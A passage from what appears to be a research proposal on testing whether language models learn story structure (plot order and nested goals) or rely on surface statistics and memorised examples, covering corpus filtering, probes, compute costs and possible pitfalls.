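The third condition is the most informative because it keeps the vocabulary, dialogue and sentence structure of fiction but removes most longer plots. The fourth tests for example completion. If the model handles Mara's story only because it has memorized the tale of the lost sheep, removing every tale like that one should lower its performance on Mara's story much more than removing the same amount of other fiction.

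The filter has to remove individual passages, perhaps using the classifiers that Johnson and colleagues trained, because removing whole sources such as Reddit would be too crude. In a similar experiment on grammar, *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) estimated that its filter had missed about 30 relevant sentences out of 1.5 million. Filters for stories would surely miss more, since an attempt and its outcome can turn up in a court report or a product review. Even a filter for a grammatical construction can be hard to reproduce. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) flagged 4.30% of a corpus as direct evidence for the passive, while the original filter had flagged 2.67%.

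A model may also learn a rule from related material. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that models still handled many grammatical constructions that researchers had removed from the training text. If a model trained without stories still follows plot order, it may have learned that order from biographies or troubleshooting guides, which also contain goals, attempts and results.

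### What each explanation predicts

Each row of this table describes a model that has the named ability but none of the stronger ones. "Usual rate" means that after any outcome, the model assigns a probability of about one third to another attempt, matching the rate in the grammar corpus.

| Explanation | Grammar and twin corpora | Probes in new settings | Swapping the plot stage | Interrupted search | Checkpoints and missing stories |
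|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface statistics | Earlier events don't help | No better than word counts | No orderly change | Usual rate | Suffers when story wording is removed |
| Example completion | Helps with familiar combinations only | Fail far from remembered stories | No change that works across settings | Returns in familiar plots only | Suffers when similar stories are removed |
| Genre signal | Earlier events don't help | Find the kind of text but not the part | No change in the next event | Usual rate | Appears early, suffers without stories |
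| State tracking | Helps where the facts settle what happens | Find who has what, but not the part | No change in the next event | Looks for the goat even if Mara doesn't want it | Mostly survives without stories |
| Plot order | Matches outcomes to goals, but can't tell whether the story is over | Find the part | Next kind of event changes, characters stay | Usual rate | Present before post-training, survives without similar stories |
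| Nesting | Matches outcomes to goals and knows when the story is over | Find the part and the open goals | Same, and swapping open goals changes what Mara returns to | Returns to what Mara wants, even at a third level | Same as plot order, but needs some nested text |

The last column is the least certain, because nobody knows how much other kinds of text teach about plots.

The interrupted search provides a hypothetical numerical example of nesting. In this example, a boat in the grammar corpus can serve four errands: finding the goat, visiting the sister, fetching a doctor and delivering a letter. When the miller hands over the oars, a predictor that uses only the current event gives the end of the story a probability of 2/3 and each errand 1/12. A perfect nested predictor also tracks that the search for the goat is still open. The figures in the two columns for the trained model are invented.

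| Next event | Current event only | Perfect nesting | Trained model, familiar obstacle | Trained model, new obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The story ends | 67% | 0% | 4% | 55% |
| Mara looks for the goat | 8% | 100% | 90% | 15% |
| Mara does another errand | 25% | 0% | 6% | 30% |
| Loss when she looks for the goat | 3.58 bits | 0 bits | 0.15 bits | 2.74 bits |

The model looks almost perfect on familiar combinations of goal and obstacle, but on new ones it does only slightly better than a predictor that keeps no information about the goat. This result would support example completion. If the model still assigned the search a probability of 85% with a new obstacle, its loss would be 0.23 bits and nesting would be the better explanation, at least for two levels.

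Researchers could also search the training text for copied wording. Russell and colleagues screened 50,672 AI stories for long word sequences shared with the human originals and flagged 0.70% as high risk, especially those based on famous stories by writers such as Poe and Dickens. Such a screen would catch a copied parable but miss one in which the model had replaced the sheep with a goat.

### The cost of the tests

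The experiment would need fairly little computing. Eldan and Li could train each of their small models in at most 30 hours on a single V100, an older data-centre GPU, and Finke and colleagues needed 12 hours on the newer A100. Training ten pairs of models on the grammar and twin corpora would take 240 GPU-hours at 12 hours per model.

Training the models on data with stories removed would take more compute. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports about 70 hours on one A6000 GPU to train a GPT-2 model on 10 billion tokens. At that rate, training three models for each of the four conditions would take about 840 hours, or 35 days, on one GPU.

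The tests on OLMo require training only the probes. Reblitz-Richardson ran his main experiments, which covered dozens of OLMo checkpoints, in about six hours on a laptop. Most of the work would be writing the events and checking natural stories by hand. If two people each spent 15 minutes on each of 300 stories, the checking would take 150 person-hours.

### What could still go wrong

The grammar corpus makes plots unusually easy to learn. If every outcome leaves four possible errands, knowing the open goals saves an average of 1.58 bits per outcome. With 1.5 outcomes in a typical 100-token story, the saving is about 0.024 bits per token, nearly 50 times the saving in the example about weddings in comedies. A small model might learn nesting from this corpus even though a much larger one never learns it from the web.

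In the experiments with stories removed, the models may instead fail the plot tests in all four conditions, since they would be trained on mixed text and similar to GPT-2 Small, which scored only 4.32 out of 10 for consistency in Eldan and Li's comparison. We would then learn nothing about the effect of stories, so a pilot should first check that the models trained on ordinary text pass at least the easier tests.

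A failed swap is hard to interpret too. The model might not represent the plot stage, or it might represent it in a way that a few fixed directions can't capture. The edited hidden state could also be so unlike a normal one that the model's predictions become erratic. So the researchers should first try the swaps on small models that already do well on new combinations of goal and obstacle.

The hardest problem is that several grammars may fit the stories equally well. A flat grammar could produce every story in the grammar corpus with one pattern for plain stories and another for nested ones, using separate categories for "outer attempt" and "inner attempt". Training a probe on outer attempts and testing it on inner ones would show whether the model uses one category for both. But a flat pattern could also use the same category in two slots, so only stories with more levels of nesting can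 distinguish a flat grammar from a recursive one.

Failure on those stories wouldn't be conclusive either, because a model could have a recursive rule but too little memory to follow it to a third level. Training new models on stories with up to three levels and testing them on stories with four and five would help distinguish a general rule from stored patterns. A model with a general rule should get worse gradually as levels are added, while one with stored patterns should fail as soon as the stories go deeper than its training data.

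This experiment may not be able to test some differences between grammars. In Thorndyke's grammar, getting the boat is part of Mara's attempt, while in Rumelhart's it is a preaction. Both grammars predict that she will look for the goat once she has the oars, so neither the model's continuations nor the swaps can show which grammar fits the model better unless the researchers find a story in which the two predict different next events.
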